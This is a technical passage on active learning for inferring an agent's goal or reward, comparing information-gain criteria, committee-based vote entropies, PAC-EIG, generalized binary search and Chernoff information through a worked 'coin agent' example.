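The same problem can arise with the coin agent. Suppose the examiner also doesn't know whether the agent likes to jump, so she splits each goal hypothesis into two, one where it does and one where it doesn't, giving four equally likely hypotheses. On a flat stretch of floor, an agent that likes jumping jumps with probability 0.99, and one that doesn't jumps with probability 0.01. Watching for a jump there provides 0.919 bits, more than test B's 0.714, so she would run the jumping test first. She would learn a lot about whether the agent likes jumping but nothing about whether it wants the coin.

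The remedy is to compute mutual information with the quantity she cares about. Call it ψ. Here ψ has two values, "get the coin" and "go right". For each value she first averages the policies of all the hypotheses that share it, and only then takes the entropy:

I(a; ψ | x) = H(a | x) − Σ P(ψ) H(a | x, ψ).

In the jumping test, the average policies for "get the coin" and "go right" both jump with probability 0.5, so the subtracted term is 1 bit and the score is zero. Test B keeps its 0.714 bits because the agent's liking for jumps has no effect there. Because she averages first, disagreement about jumping now counts as noise. Whether an action's unpredictability counts as disagreement or noise therefore depends on what she is trying to find out.

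Houlsby and colleagues included this version in 2011. They divide a model's parameters into parameters of interest and *nuisance parameters*, and average over the nuisance parameters in the same way. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) defines expected information gain for any quantity of interest, with BALD as the case where that quantity is the whole set of model parameters. When ψ depends only on the hypothesis, the targeted score cannot exceed the full one, because information about the whole hypothesis is the information about ψ plus whatever the action reveals about the rest once ψ is known, and neither part can be negative.

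### Targeting the agent's future actions

Some examiners want to know the goal only to predict what the agent will do later. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) calls the information a sample provides about a new outcome *predictive information*, and contrasts it with Lindley's information about the parameter. Bickford Smith and colleagues use a version called *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. It is the mutual information between a test's outcome and the outcome in a new situation drawn at random from those where the model will have to make predictions. They prove that EPIG is never larger than BALD.

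Suppose the agent will be deployed in levels like test B, with the coin to the left. One run of B lowers the entropy of the agent's predicted move in the next such level from 1 bit to 0.453, whichever way the agent moves in the test, so EPIG is 0.547 bits. This is less than the 0.714 bits that B gives about the goal, because the future move is partly random. If every deployment level were like test E, EPIG would be zero for all tests, since both goals predict the same behavior there.

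That is the right answer if the examiner has described the deployment levels correctly. But an agent with an unintended goal is most likely to surprise people in a situation nobody listed. An examiner who worries about such situations has a reason to keep trying to learn the goal itself, even if some of what she learns never matters.

### PAC-EIG and the regret of a learned policy

Bajgar and colleagues instead study a learner that watches an expert and must then act by itself, following what they call an *apprentice policy*. They want this policy to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Once the learner knows which action is best in some state, finding out how much better that action is does not help with this goal.

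Their target is therefore the apprentice's regret. For a reward function r, a state s and an alternative action b, they define

R(s, b) = max{0, Q(s, b; r) − Q(s, π_A(s); r)},

where π_A(s) is the action the apprentice would take. This is how much the apprentice loses by not taking b. They replace the number with one of three labels:

- "correct" if R(s, b) is zero
- "approximately correct" if it is above zero but below ε(1 − γ)
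- "not correct" if it is ε(1 − γ) or more

Here γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The threshold includes 1 − γ because losses accumulate. An apprentice that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total.

Let E stand for the labels of all states and actions together, and τ for the trajectory that the expert would produce from a starting state s. Then

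PAC-EIG(s) = I(τ; E | s).

Bajgar and colleagues also define *Reward-EIG*, which replaces E with the reward function r and so measures information about the whole reward. To compute PAC-EIG from a sample of possible rewards, they average the expert's action probabilities over all the rewards that produce the same labels. The same averaging removed the agent's liking for jumps from the examiner's score.

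In a small invented example, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG select different states. In the first state, the learner knows that the first action is better, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 4. In the second, one action is better by 0.5, but the learner doesn't know which. The possibilities in each state are equally likely, the expert follows the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, and each demonstration is a single action. In the first state, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.73 or 0.98, depending on the reward, so a demonstration yields 0.108 bits about the reward. In the second, the expert takes the first action with probability 0.62 or 0.38, so a demonstration yields only 0.044 bits. Reward-EIG therefore selects the first state. PAC-EIG is zero there, because the apprentice's choice is correct under both possibilities, so it selects the second state, where all 0.044 bits bear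 on which action the apprentice should take.

PAC-EIG still gives mistakes in rarely visited states the same weight as mistakes in common ones. A weighted variant multiplies the regret in each state by the apprentice's expected number of visits there, counting later visits less, before assigning the labels.

The method comes with a guarantee whose proof uses the divergence form of mutual information. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be some state where the apprentice's action has a real chance of being best and also a real chance of being clearly worse than some alternative. A Boltzmann expert would act differently in the two cases, so both of its policies can't coincide with their average. The mean divergence is then above zero, and a demonstration in that state is worth at least

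δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / [4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S|],

in natural units, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the labels, so it can't go on gaining at least this much forever, and it must eventually meet the condition.

The bound gives little information about how long that takes. With two actions, 100 states, δ = 0.1, β = 1 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is less than a millionth of a unit per demonstration, and the corresponding limit on the expected number of demonstrations is about 390 million. The theorem does rule out getting stuck permanently, as a learner guided by predictive entropy does in the "jail" square. The guaranteed gain must also shrink to zero as β does, because an expert that acts entirely at random reveals nothing.

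### Scoring agreement between hypotheses

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what matters in another way. She supplies a function f(g, g′) that measures how well two hypotheses agree in the respects she cares about. The score of a test is the agreement she expects between two hypotheses drawn independently from her beliefs after the result:

Σ P(a | x) Σ P(g | a, x) P(g′ | a, x) f(g, g′),

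where the inner sum runs over all pairs of hypotheses. In their setting the hypotheses are reward functions and the actions are a person's answers. One choice of f compares the answers that two reward functions predict, and another compares how they rank a set of trajectories. The designer can compute either on the situations where the robot will use the reward, even if the questions come from somewhere else. In one of their simulated tasks, for instance, people's answers concern one model of robot arm and the reward is for another.

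For the examiner with four hypotheses, f could be 1 when two hypotheses agree on "get the coin" or "go right", whatever they imply about jumping, and 0 otherwise. The score is then the probability that two draws from her updated beliefs have the same goal. It is 0.5 before any test and stays at 0.5 after the jumping test, test A or test E. After test B it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The calculation resembles the Gini impurity behind volume removal, which gave test A its top score. But volume removal applies it to the forecast of the action, while this score applies it to beliefs about the goal, which a coin toss leaves unchanged.

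This score equals mutual information only in special cases. Ellis and colleagues obtain one by letting f be the logarithm of a hypothesis's updated probability, which stretches their definition because f then depends on the data as well as the hypotheses. They also show that choosing one query at a time comes close to the best possible plan if the expected agreement has diminishing returns, but they acknowledge that the usual scores in active reward learning lack this property.

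### What a narrow target can miss

Choosing a narrower target can make an examiner who picks one test at a time overlook a test that is useful only as preparation for another. Suppose she thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that her recording software has swapped "left" and "right". Test B then gives no information about the goal, because a recorded move right is equally likely from either kind of agent. Test E gives none either, because both goals predict the same move there. If her target is the goal alone, both tests score zero and she has no reason to run either.

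Yet E would nearly settle whether the labels are swapped, because the agent almost always moves right in it. After one run of E, test B would give 0.547 bits of information about the goal. An examiner who scored tests on information about the goal and the labels together would give each test 0.714 bits at the start, and would run both. She could also score only information about the goal but evaluate the tests in pairs, though she would then have many more combinations to compare.

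## Committee votes and what they leave out

An examiner with thousands of goal hypotheses may not be able to average over all of them for every test. She can instead take a small *committee* of hypotheses, compare their predictions, and run the test on which they disagree most. Active-learning researchers use committees this way to choose which examples a person should label. They measure disagreement in several ways, and some of these measures bring back the problem that mutual information solved.

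### Even splits and certain answers

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the method in *Query by Committee* (1992) for learning a hidden rule that answers yes or no to every question. The learner draws committee members at random from the *version space*, the set of rules that agree with every answer so far. It looks for a question that half the members answer "yes" and half answer "no", gets the true answer, and draws a new committee from the rules that remain.

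The paper's simplest example is a guessing game. The hidden rule is a number between 0 and 1, and each question asks whether it lies above or below a chosen point, so the version space is always an interval. A question about the midpoint halves the interval and yields exactly 1 bit. A question about a random point between 0 and 1 will usually miss a short interval, in which case the learner already knows the answer. For an interval of length L, the expected gain from such a question is L/2 nats, or about 0.007 bits when L is 0.01. If the learner instead draws two members from the interval and asks about a random point between them, the expected gain is 0.82 bits, however short the interval is.

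This difference accumulates over many questions. In the guessing game, the learner's error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random questions, but exponentially with the number of questions the committee chooses. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) shows that the error falls exponentially whenever the information gain of a two-member committee stays above some positive bound.

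An even split is ideal here because it maximizes predictive entropy, which equals mutual information when every rule predicts every answer with certainty.

The argument no longer holds when answers are partly random. First, an answer doesn't eliminate any hypothesis. A move right in test B counts against "get the coin", but an agent with that goal still makes the move 5 percent of the time. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) point out in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* that the idea of a hypothesis being consistent with the data generally doesn't apply to probabilistic models. They draw committee members from the posterior distribution instead, so that better-supported hypotheses appear more often. Second, a vote for an action doesn't show how strongly a hypothesis predicts it. An even split can mean that the hypotheses make strong, conflicting predictions,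 as in test B, or that they all predict nearly even odds, as in test D.

### Hard votes

The simplest extension gives each member one vote, for the action that its policy makes most likely. This is a *hard vote*. If n(a) of the C members vote for action a, the *hard vote entropy* of a test is

−Σ [n(a)/C] log₂ [n(a)/C], summing over the actions a.

*Fair active learning* (Elie, Hillairet and colleagues, 2021) credits this score to *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dagan and Engelson, 1995). Dagan and Engelson used committees to train a program that labels words with their parts of speech.

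Suppose the examiner's committee has one member for "get the coin" and one for "go right". They vote for different moves in test B, which scores 1 bit, and for the same move in test E, which scores 0. Both results are reasonable. But in test D, the members' probabilities of a move right are 0.49 and 0.51, so they vote for different moves and the test also scores 1 bit. In test C, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, so both members vote "right" and the test scores 0.

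If B is unavailable, the examiner will therefore run D. She would need about 670 runs of D to expect as much information as from one run of C. She is also likely to keep choosing D, because each result barely changes her beliefs, so a large committee drawn from them would still split almost evenly.

Test A's score depends on how the program breaks ties, because neither move is more likely under either goal. If the program always takes the first action on its list, both members vote alike and A scores 0. If each member breaks the tie at random, the two votes differ half the time, so A scores 0.5 bits on average. A large committee that breaks ties at random splits almost evenly and scores close to 1 bit. In practice the program may compute the probabilities by approximate planning, and then rounding errors can decide the vote.

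Without ties, hard vote entropy equals the mutual information for a hypothetical agent that always takes its most likely action. One run of D would reveal that agent's goal, and C would reveal nothing about it. The score is wrong for the real agent because it often takes its less likely action, and how often can depend on its goal.

Hard votes do remove noise when the hypotheses agree on the most likely outcome. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55. A model with the correct probability always predicts heads and is wrong 45 percent of the time, but more flips won't improve its predictions. A learner that chooses tests by how uncertain its predictions are would keep flipping the coin, whereas a committee whose members all have the correct probability would vote unanimously for heads, so it would stop.

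But the committee has to learn the bias first. Suppose every bias was equally likely at the start and the coin has landed heads in 55 of 100 flips. About 16 percent of members drawn from the posterior will still assign tails the higher probability, which gives a hard vote entropy of 0.63 bits. The next flip would provide only about 0.007 bits of information about the bias. After 550 heads in 1,000 flips, the hard vote entropy falls to about 0.01 bits.

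Argamon-Engelson and Dagan also have a different purpose from the examiner's. They want a classifier that picks the right label, so they look for examples where uncertainty about the model changes which label it picks. An example is of little use to them if every committee member picks the same label, even if the members assign that label very different probabilities. The examiner wants to know the agent's goal, and test C helps with that even though both goals favor the same move.

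### Sampled votes and averaged predictions

Each member can also vote by drawing an action from its policy. In test C, the "get the coin" member would then vote "right" 55 percent of the time and "left" 45 percent of the time. The entropy of these votes is the *sampled vote entropy*. It seems to correct the fault of hard votes by taking the probabilities into account.

Sampling each member's vote takes its action probabilities into account, but again mixes the agent's randomness with disagreement about its goals. If the examiner draws members from the posterior, she gets goal g with probability P(g) and then action a with probability π(a | x, g). Each vote is therefore an independent draw from her averaged forecast, P(a | x). As the committee grows, the vote shares approach the forecast and their entropy approaches predictive entropy, which is 1 bit for tests A, B and D.

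With a committee of two, drawn independently from the posterior, a test scores 1 bit if the votes differ and 0 if they match. The test's average score is the probability that two draws from the forecast differ, which is the Gini impurity behind volume removal. A, B and D again all score 0.5.

A small committee can look better than this if the examiner appoints one member for each goal instead of drawing them at random. The two votes then differ with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 in B and 0.5 in A, so she correctly prefers B. This works because she never compares two members with the same goal. B's advantage over A shrinks as she adds members. With 50 members for each goal, the average scores are 0.999 bits for B and 0.993 for A.

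She can also skip the voting, average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result. Elie and colleagues call a member's probabilities a *soft vote*. If she weights each member by its posterior probability, the average is P(a | x) and its entropy is the predictive entropy.

Researchers use "vote entropy" for more than one of these quantities, which causes confusion. Ishida, Beck and colleagues (2018) use it for two in *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning*, a paper on choosing which exploding stars to examine with a spectrograph to determine their type. They first apply the term to the entropy of the committee's averaged probabilities, then to the entropy of hard votes, which they present as an approximation. On test C, the averaged version gives 0.811 bits and the hard-vote version gives 0. If every member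 agreed that one type had probability 0.55 and another 0.45, the scores would be 0.99 bits and 0.

What counts as a committee member can be unclear. Ishida and colleagues' main classifier was a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that each vote for a type, and they used the share of votes as the forest's probability. The entropy of that probability is the uncertainty of a single forecast if we treat the forest as one model, but a hard vote entropy if we treat each tree as a member.

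### Mean KL disagreement

*Mean KL disagreement* uses the members' probabilities without turning them into votes. Let π_c be the prediction of member c, and let p̄ be the average of all C predictions. The score is

(1/C) Σ D(π_c ‖ p̄), summing over the members c.

Elie and colleagues credit this score to a 1998 paper by McCallum and Nigam. If the examiner weights the members by their posterior probabilities, both in p̄ and in the outer average, the score is the divergence form of mutual information. The table shows the scores on the coin tests when each goal has probability 1/2. In a large committee, scores from sampled votes approach those in the soft-vote column.

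| Test | Hard vote entropy (bits) | Average sampled vote entropy, two members drawn at random (bits) | Soft vote entropy (bits) | Mean KL disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1, depending on ties | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.714 |
| C | 0 | 0.375 | 0.811 | 0.172 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| E | 0 | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0 |

The weights matter once the evidence favors some hypotheses over others. Suppose the examiner adds a third goal, and earlier tests have reduced its probability to 0.01, leaving 0.495 for each of the other two. Each goal predicts the agent's action with certainty. One available test separates the third goal from the other two. A second test separates "get the coin" from "go right", and the third goal predicts the same action as "go right". An unweighted committee of three gives both tests a score of 0.918 bits. With the correct weights, the first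 test scores 0.08 bits and the second almost exactly 1. An examiner who draws her committee from the posterior doesn't need explicit weights, because likely hypotheses are drawn more often.

The direction of the divergence matters too. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2013) compares three ways to average the divergence over a committee: from each member to the committee average, from the committee average to each member, and between all pairs of members. Only the first gives the information gain. The pairwise score is the sum of the other two.

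All three scores are zero for A and E, and they rank B above C and C above D. However, they can give different tests the highest score. In test F, an agent that wants the coin moves right with probability 0.5, and one that wants to go right always moves right. F's mutual information is 0.311 bits, less than half of B's, but its reversed and pairwise scores are infinite because the average prediction gives some probability to moving left, which the "go right" policy rules out. If that policy moved left once in a million moves, the pairwise score would be 2.49 bits for F and 1.91 for B, so it would still select the wrong test. The reversed and pairwise scores put too much weight on actions that are nearly impossible under one hypothesis.

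Steck and Jaakkola nevertheless use the pairwise score because it needs fewer committee members. They want to learn networks of variables, such as genes that regulate one another, by intervening on some variables and observing the rest. Mean KL disagreement can't exceed log₂ C bits for a committee of C members. If the outcome of an intervention has ten unrelated parts that would each provide 1 bit, the total is 10 bits, but a committee needs at least 1,024 members to score that high, and a committee of two can't score above 1 bit. The pairwise score adds up correctly over unrelated parts even with two members.

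Researchers also differ on how to form the average. *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences* (Hino and Eguchi, 2022) forms the committee's consensus by averaging the *natural parameters* of the predictions, which for two actions are the log odds. If the agent follows the Boltzmann model, this consensus is the policy of an agent whose value for each action is the average of that action's values under the different goals.

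In test C, averaging the log-odds gives a consensus probability of 0.83 for a move right, compared with 0.75 if we average the probabilities. The mean divergence from this consensus is 0.200 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.172. It can never be lower than the mutual information, because for any consensus q

Σ P(g) D(π(· | x, g) ‖ q) = I(x) + D(P(· | x) ‖ q).

The last term is the amount added by using a consensus other than the averaged forecast. It is zero in A and E, where the policies are identical, so shared noise still doesn't raise the score. But it can change the ranking of informative tests.

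### Generalized binary search

Binary search finds a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. *Generalized binary search* extends this idea to other kinds of hypotheses. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) adapts it to a learner that asks an expert what to do in chosen states and infers the expert's reward function from the answers.

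For each candidate reward g, let h(x, a; g) be 1 if a is a best action in state x and −1 if it is not. The strength of the leading vote is

W(x) = max over a of Σ P(g) h(x, a; g), summing over the hypotheses g.

In its simplest version, the method queries the state where W is lowest. With two equally likely goals and two actions, W is 0 when the goals recommend different actions and 1 when they share a best action. Tests B and D therefore score 0, and C and E score 1. Test A also scores 1, because both moves are best under both goals. The method avoids the exact tie in A, but it can't tell a near-tie from a real disagreement.

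The learner allows for noise when it updates its beliefs. Let η be the assumed probability that the expert takes an action that isn't best. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by 1 − η if the answer was a best action under that hypothesis and by η if it wasn't, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An answer that isn't a best action under a hypothesis therefore counts against it but doesn't rule it out.

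Melo and Lopes require η to be at least as high as the true error rate, because otherwise the learner treats mistakes as stronger evidence than they are. In test B the agent takes the less likely move 5 percent of the time, so an examiner might set η to 0.05. If she used the same value in D, a single move to the right would raise the probability of "go right" from 0.50 to 0.95, when it should rise only to 0.51. Half the time she would end up almost certain of the wrong goal, whichever goal the agent had.

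The simplified update also makes test C useless. Moving left there is not a best action under either goal, so the rule multiplies both probabilities by η and the odds don't change. Bayes' rule with the full policies would have lowered the probability of "go right" from 0.50 to 0.10. An examiner who chooses tests by hard vote entropy can still use the full policies to interpret the results.

The method comes with a guarantee. If there are N hypotheses and certain conditions hold, the probability that the leading one is wrong after t queries is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ. When there are two actions, λ can't exceed a quarter of the smallest value that the following expression takes in any state:

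(1 − 2η) [(1 − ρ)/(1 − η) − ρ/η],

where ρ is the true error rate in that state. Suppose there are two hypotheses and the learner wants to be right with probability 0.95. If ρ is 0.05 everywhere, the best choice of η is about 0.19, and the guarantee requires at least 25 queries. But the theorem also requires η to exceed the highest error rate in any state. A single state like D, with an error rate of 0.49, pushes η above 0.49 everywhere. The guarantee then requires about 74,000 queries, even if the learner could have settled the question with a few queries in another state.

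For the coin agent, the guarantee is vacuous because its rate λ falls to zero if some hypothesis recommends the same action in every state, as "go right" does. The examiner can still find the goal by running test B.

Melo and Lopes compared their method with *imitation query-by-committee*, an earlier algorithm by Judah and colleagues that selects states by another vote entropy. Each hypothesis votes for all of its best actions, including ties. Test A then scores 0, because every hypothesis votes for both moves and the logarithm of 1 is zero. But the vote shares no longer have to sum to 1, which can inflate the score. Suppose half the hypotheses are tied between actions 1 and 2, and the other half between 3 and 4. Each action gets votes from half the hypotheses, so the score is 2 bits, although the answer can reveal only which half is right, which is 1 bit of information.

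The comparison used randomly generated decision problems and three larger tasks, averaging results over 200 trials for each problem. The two methods performed about equally well in most cases, but imitation query-by-committee fell further behind as the number of actions grew. The simulated expert made errors at the same rate, 0.1, in every state, and the learner was given this rate. The expert therefore erred no more often when actions were nearly tied than in other states, so the results give little evidence about how much ignoring that kind of noise worsens performance.

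### When the action is a number

The same choice arises when the agent's action is a number, such as its speed. Suppose that under goal g the speed in test x has mean m(x, g), plus random noise with variance σ²(x) that is the same for every goal. Let τ²(x) be the variance of the means across the committee, weighted by the probabilities of the goals. The *total predictive variance* is then

τ²(x) + σ²(x).

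This is the variance of the examiner's averaged forecast, and like predictive entropy it rises with noise. If she instead uses only τ²(x), the *variance of the means*, she measures how much the hypotheses disagree but ignores noise, which determines how clearly a single observation can reveal that disagreement.

Mutual information compares the two. The entropy of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe v). If the noise and the spread of the means are both Gaussian, subtracting within-hypothesis entropy from predictive entropy gives

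I(x) = ½ log₂(2πe [τ² + σ²]) − ½ log₂(2πe σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²).

Consider two tests in which the means have a variance of 1.

| Noise variance | Total predictive variance | Variance of the means | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 0.007 |

Total predictive variance favors the noisier test by a factor of 100. The variance of the means gives both tests the same score, even though one observation in the quieter test provides more than 460 times as much information. Mutual information also doesn't depend on the units. Switching from meters per second to centimeters per second multiplies both variances by 10,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. This matters if the examiner must choose between a test that measures speed and one that measures a steering angle.

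Mean KL disagreement with a consensus, in the style of Hino and Eguchi, also depends only on this ratio. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², in nats, so the score is τ²/(2σ²). Converted to bits, this is 72 for the quieter test and 0.007 for the noisier one. The score ranks the two tests correctly and is accurate when noise dominates, but it greatly overstates how much information the quieter test can provide.

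The Gaussian formula can also overstate how much information a test provides. If the examiner has only two equally likely goals, with means of −1 and 1, the variance of the means is 1, but no test can provide more than the 1 bit needed to tell the goals apart. For a given τ² and Gaussian noise, the formula is an upper limit, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

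The formula also assumes that the noise is the same under every goal. Suppose two equally likely goals both predict an average speed change of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 under one goal and 10 under the other. The variance of the means is 0, so an examiner using that score would never run the test. Yet a single observation would provide about 0.6 bits of information about the goal, because a change near 0 would favor the goal with less noise by about 10 to 1, and a change of 15 would almost rule it out.

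## Repeated runs, trajectories and entropy over policies

So far, each test has given the examiner a single action. But she can often reset a level and run it again, or let the agent keep playing and record every move. Mutual information applies in both cases because its definition doesn't require the outcome to be a single action. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014), for example, defines it for a vector of any number of measurements. However, the best test when the examiner sees one action may not be the best when she sees a hundred.

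### What repetition can reveal

Suppose the examiner runs test x n times and resets the agent each time, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. If she knew the goal, the actions would be independent draws from one policy, and their joint entropy would be n times the entropy of a single action. The information from all n runs is therefore

Iₙ(x) = H(a₁, …, aₙ | x) − n Σ P(g) H(a | x, g).

In test A, both goals give every sequence of n moves the same probability, 1/2ⁿ. Both terms are therefore n bits, and the information is zero however long she continues.

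Test D also looks like a coin toss, but the agent moves right with probability 0.51 if its goal is "go right" and 0.49 if its goal is "get the coin", so enough runs will separate the two goals. Suppose she chooses "go right" if the agent moves right in more than half of n runs. If that is the true goal, the expected number of moves right is 0.51n, with a standard deviation of √(0.51 × 0.49 × n), or about 0.5√n. She makes a mistake if the count falls more than 0.01n below its expected value, which is 0.01n / 0.5√n = 0.02√n standard deviations. If the count is normally distributed, this happens 5 percent of the time when 0.02√n = 1.645, so she needs n = (1.645/0.02)² ≈ 6,800 runs. By symmetry, the error rate is the same if the goal is "get the coin".

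| Test | Information from one run (bits) | Limit with unlimited runs (bits) | Runs needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| B | 0.714 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.172 | 1 | 11 |
| D | 0.0003 | 1 | About 6,800 |
| E | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The limits in the table follow from a general rule. Put two hypotheses in the same group if they predict exactly the same action probabilities in test x. As the runs accumulate, the observed frequencies settle on the true probabilities, which identify the group. They can never say which member of the group is true, because every sequence of actions is equally likely under all of them. The information therefore rises toward the entropy of the grouping,

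H(G) = −Σ P(G) log₂ P(G), summing over the groups G.

Each run adds no more information about the agent's goals than the one before it. The examiner becomes less uncertain about the next action as she learns, but the amount she subtracts for the agent's randomness stays the same. In test B, the first run provides 0.714 bits and the second only 0.167.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when the unknown goal is a list of numerical weights on features. Their learner chooses the dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions lead to new states, and receives a batch of expert trajectories under them. For each direction in which the weights could change, they compute a *curvature*, which measures how strongly the expert's policy would respond. The higher the curvature, the fewer demonstrations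 the learner needs. If it is zero, no number of trajectories will reveal the weights in that direction. This happens, for example, when a change in the reward affects only states that the expert can't reach, and the learner can fix it by changing the dynamics.

Curvature also separates two kinds of tie. In a one-step test with two actions, it works out to

β p (1 − p) (v · Δ)²,

where p is the probability of the first action, v the direction of change in the weights, and Δ the difference between the two actions' features. If the actions have identical features, as in the "jail" square, Δ is zero and so is the curvature. But if the features differ and the actions merely happen to be equally good under the learner's current best guess, then p is 1/2 and the curvature is as high as it can be for that Δ. A small change in the weights would tip the balance. A tie under every hypothesis is useless,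 while a tie under the leading hypothesis can be a good place to measure its weights more precisely.

Because the curvature depends on the unknown weights, Villin and colleagues' learner first cycles through all the available dynamics. Once its estimate is reliable, it picks the dynamics that would add the most information in some direction, relative to what it has already collected there.

### When more runs change the ranking

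Suppose there are four equally likely goals and two tests. In the "clean" test, the agent always moves right under two of the goals and always moves left under the other two. In the "graded" test, the agent moves right with probability 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 or 0.95, depending on its goal.

One run of the clean test rules out two of the four goals and provides 1 bit. Further runs provide nothing, because the agent will do the same thing again. In the graded test, the forecast is fifty-fifty, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. The average within-hypothesis entropy is 0.61 bits, so one run provides only 0.39 bits on average. But all four goals predict different probabilities, so the total information from repeated runs approaches 2 bits.

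| Number of runs | Clean test (bits) | Graded test (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

From the fifth run on, the graded test is more informative than the clean one. An examiner who chooses the test that is most informative for a single action and then runs it a hundred times will get half the information she could have had.

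The ranking can change even with two goals, where every informative test has the same limit of 1 bit. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) analyzes an example due to Azrieli that is easy to adapt to the coin agent. In one level, the agent jumps on the spot half the time, whatever its goal. The other half of the time, it moves left if it wants the coin and right if it wants to go right. In a second level, it never jumps, but it moves in the direction its goal favors only 90 percent of the time.

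A single run of the first level settles the question half the time and otherwise reveals nothing, so it provides 0.5 bits, while a run of the second provides 0.531. Two runs of the first level provide more information than two of the second, 0.750 bits compared with 0.742. Each run of the first level halves the examiner's error rate. In the second level, each run eventually multiplies the error rate by about 0.6, and from the tenth run onward the rate is always higher than in the first.

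Mu and colleagues studied when one experiment becomes better than another for every possible decision after enough runs of each. Outside some borderline cases, this happens exactly when the first has higher *Rényi divergences*, which measure how different two distributions are and include the KL divergence. These divergences add up over independent runs, so they rank two tests the same way for one run or a thousand. Mutual information doesn't add up this way because it depends on the examiner's beliefs, which change after every run.

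For long series of runs there is a simpler number. The *Chernoff information* between two action distributions p and q is

C(p, q) = −log₂ min Σ p(a)ˢ q(a)¹⁻ˢ, taking the minimum over s between 0 and 1.

With two goals, the error rate after n runs eventually falls roughly as 2 to the power −nC, where C is the Chernoff information in bits. The Chernoff information is 1.20 bits in test B, 0.20 in test C and 0.0003 in test D. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) recounts the standard result that, with more than two goals, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the rate. In the graded test, that pair has probabilities 0.35 and 0.65 and a Chernoff information of 0.068 bits, so the error rate eventually halves about every 15 runs. In the clean test, the hardest pair has a Chernoff information of zero because both goals predict the same move, so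 repeated runs can't tell them apart.

Tang and Han (2026), in *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck*, compare mutual information and Chernoff information as criteria for compressing observations that bear on two hypotheses. Whenever the criteria favor different compression schemes, the scheme with more mutual information leaves less uncertainty about which hypothesis is true after one observation, but the scheme with more Chernoff information leaves less once there are enough observations.

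The examiner can still use mutual information to choose tests if she can update her beliefs after each run and switch. After one run of the clean test, she would see that a second would provide no information and move to the graded test. Suppose the clean test separates the goals with probabilities 0.05 and 0.65 on the graded test from those with 0.35 and 0.95. One run of each test then provides 1.32 bits in total, more than two runs of either test alone. The reversal matters when she has to commit to a test in advance, for instance because a new level takes a day to build but only seconds to run. She should then treat the whole series of runs as one test and compute Iₙ for the number of runs she can do.

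### Entropy over policies

Another approach is to score the examiner's uncertainty about the action probabilities themselves. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a criterion for a learner that asks an expert what to do in chosen states. They observed that uncertainty about the reward doesn't always produce uncertainty about behavior, because all the candidate rewards may imply the same policy in some state. Asking about that state is then pointless.

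Each hypothesis gives action a some probability in test x. Since the examiner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, that probability is itself uncertain for her. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and add up the probabilities of the hypotheses that fall in each:

μ(k; x, a) = Σ P(g), summing over the hypotheses g for which π(a | x, g) lies in bin k.

They compute the entropy of these bin totals for each action and average over the actions:

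L(x) = (1/|A|) Σ H(μ(·; x, a)), summing over the actions a.

The learner queries the state where L is highest. The method uses bins because the set of possible rewards is usually continuous, and the entropy of a continuous distribution lacks some useful properties of discrete entropy, such as never being negative.

| Test | Entropy over policies, 10 bins (bits) | Entropy over policies, 5 bins (bits) | Mutual information from one run (bits) |
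|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.172 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The criterion handles shared noise correctly. Tests A and E both score zero because the two goals predict the same probabilities in each test, whether even or lopsided. But with ten bins it can't distinguish B, C and D, even though the examiner would need one run of B, 11 of C or 6,800 of D to reach the same error rate. It measures whether two policies differ, but not how many actions the examiner would need to detect the difference.

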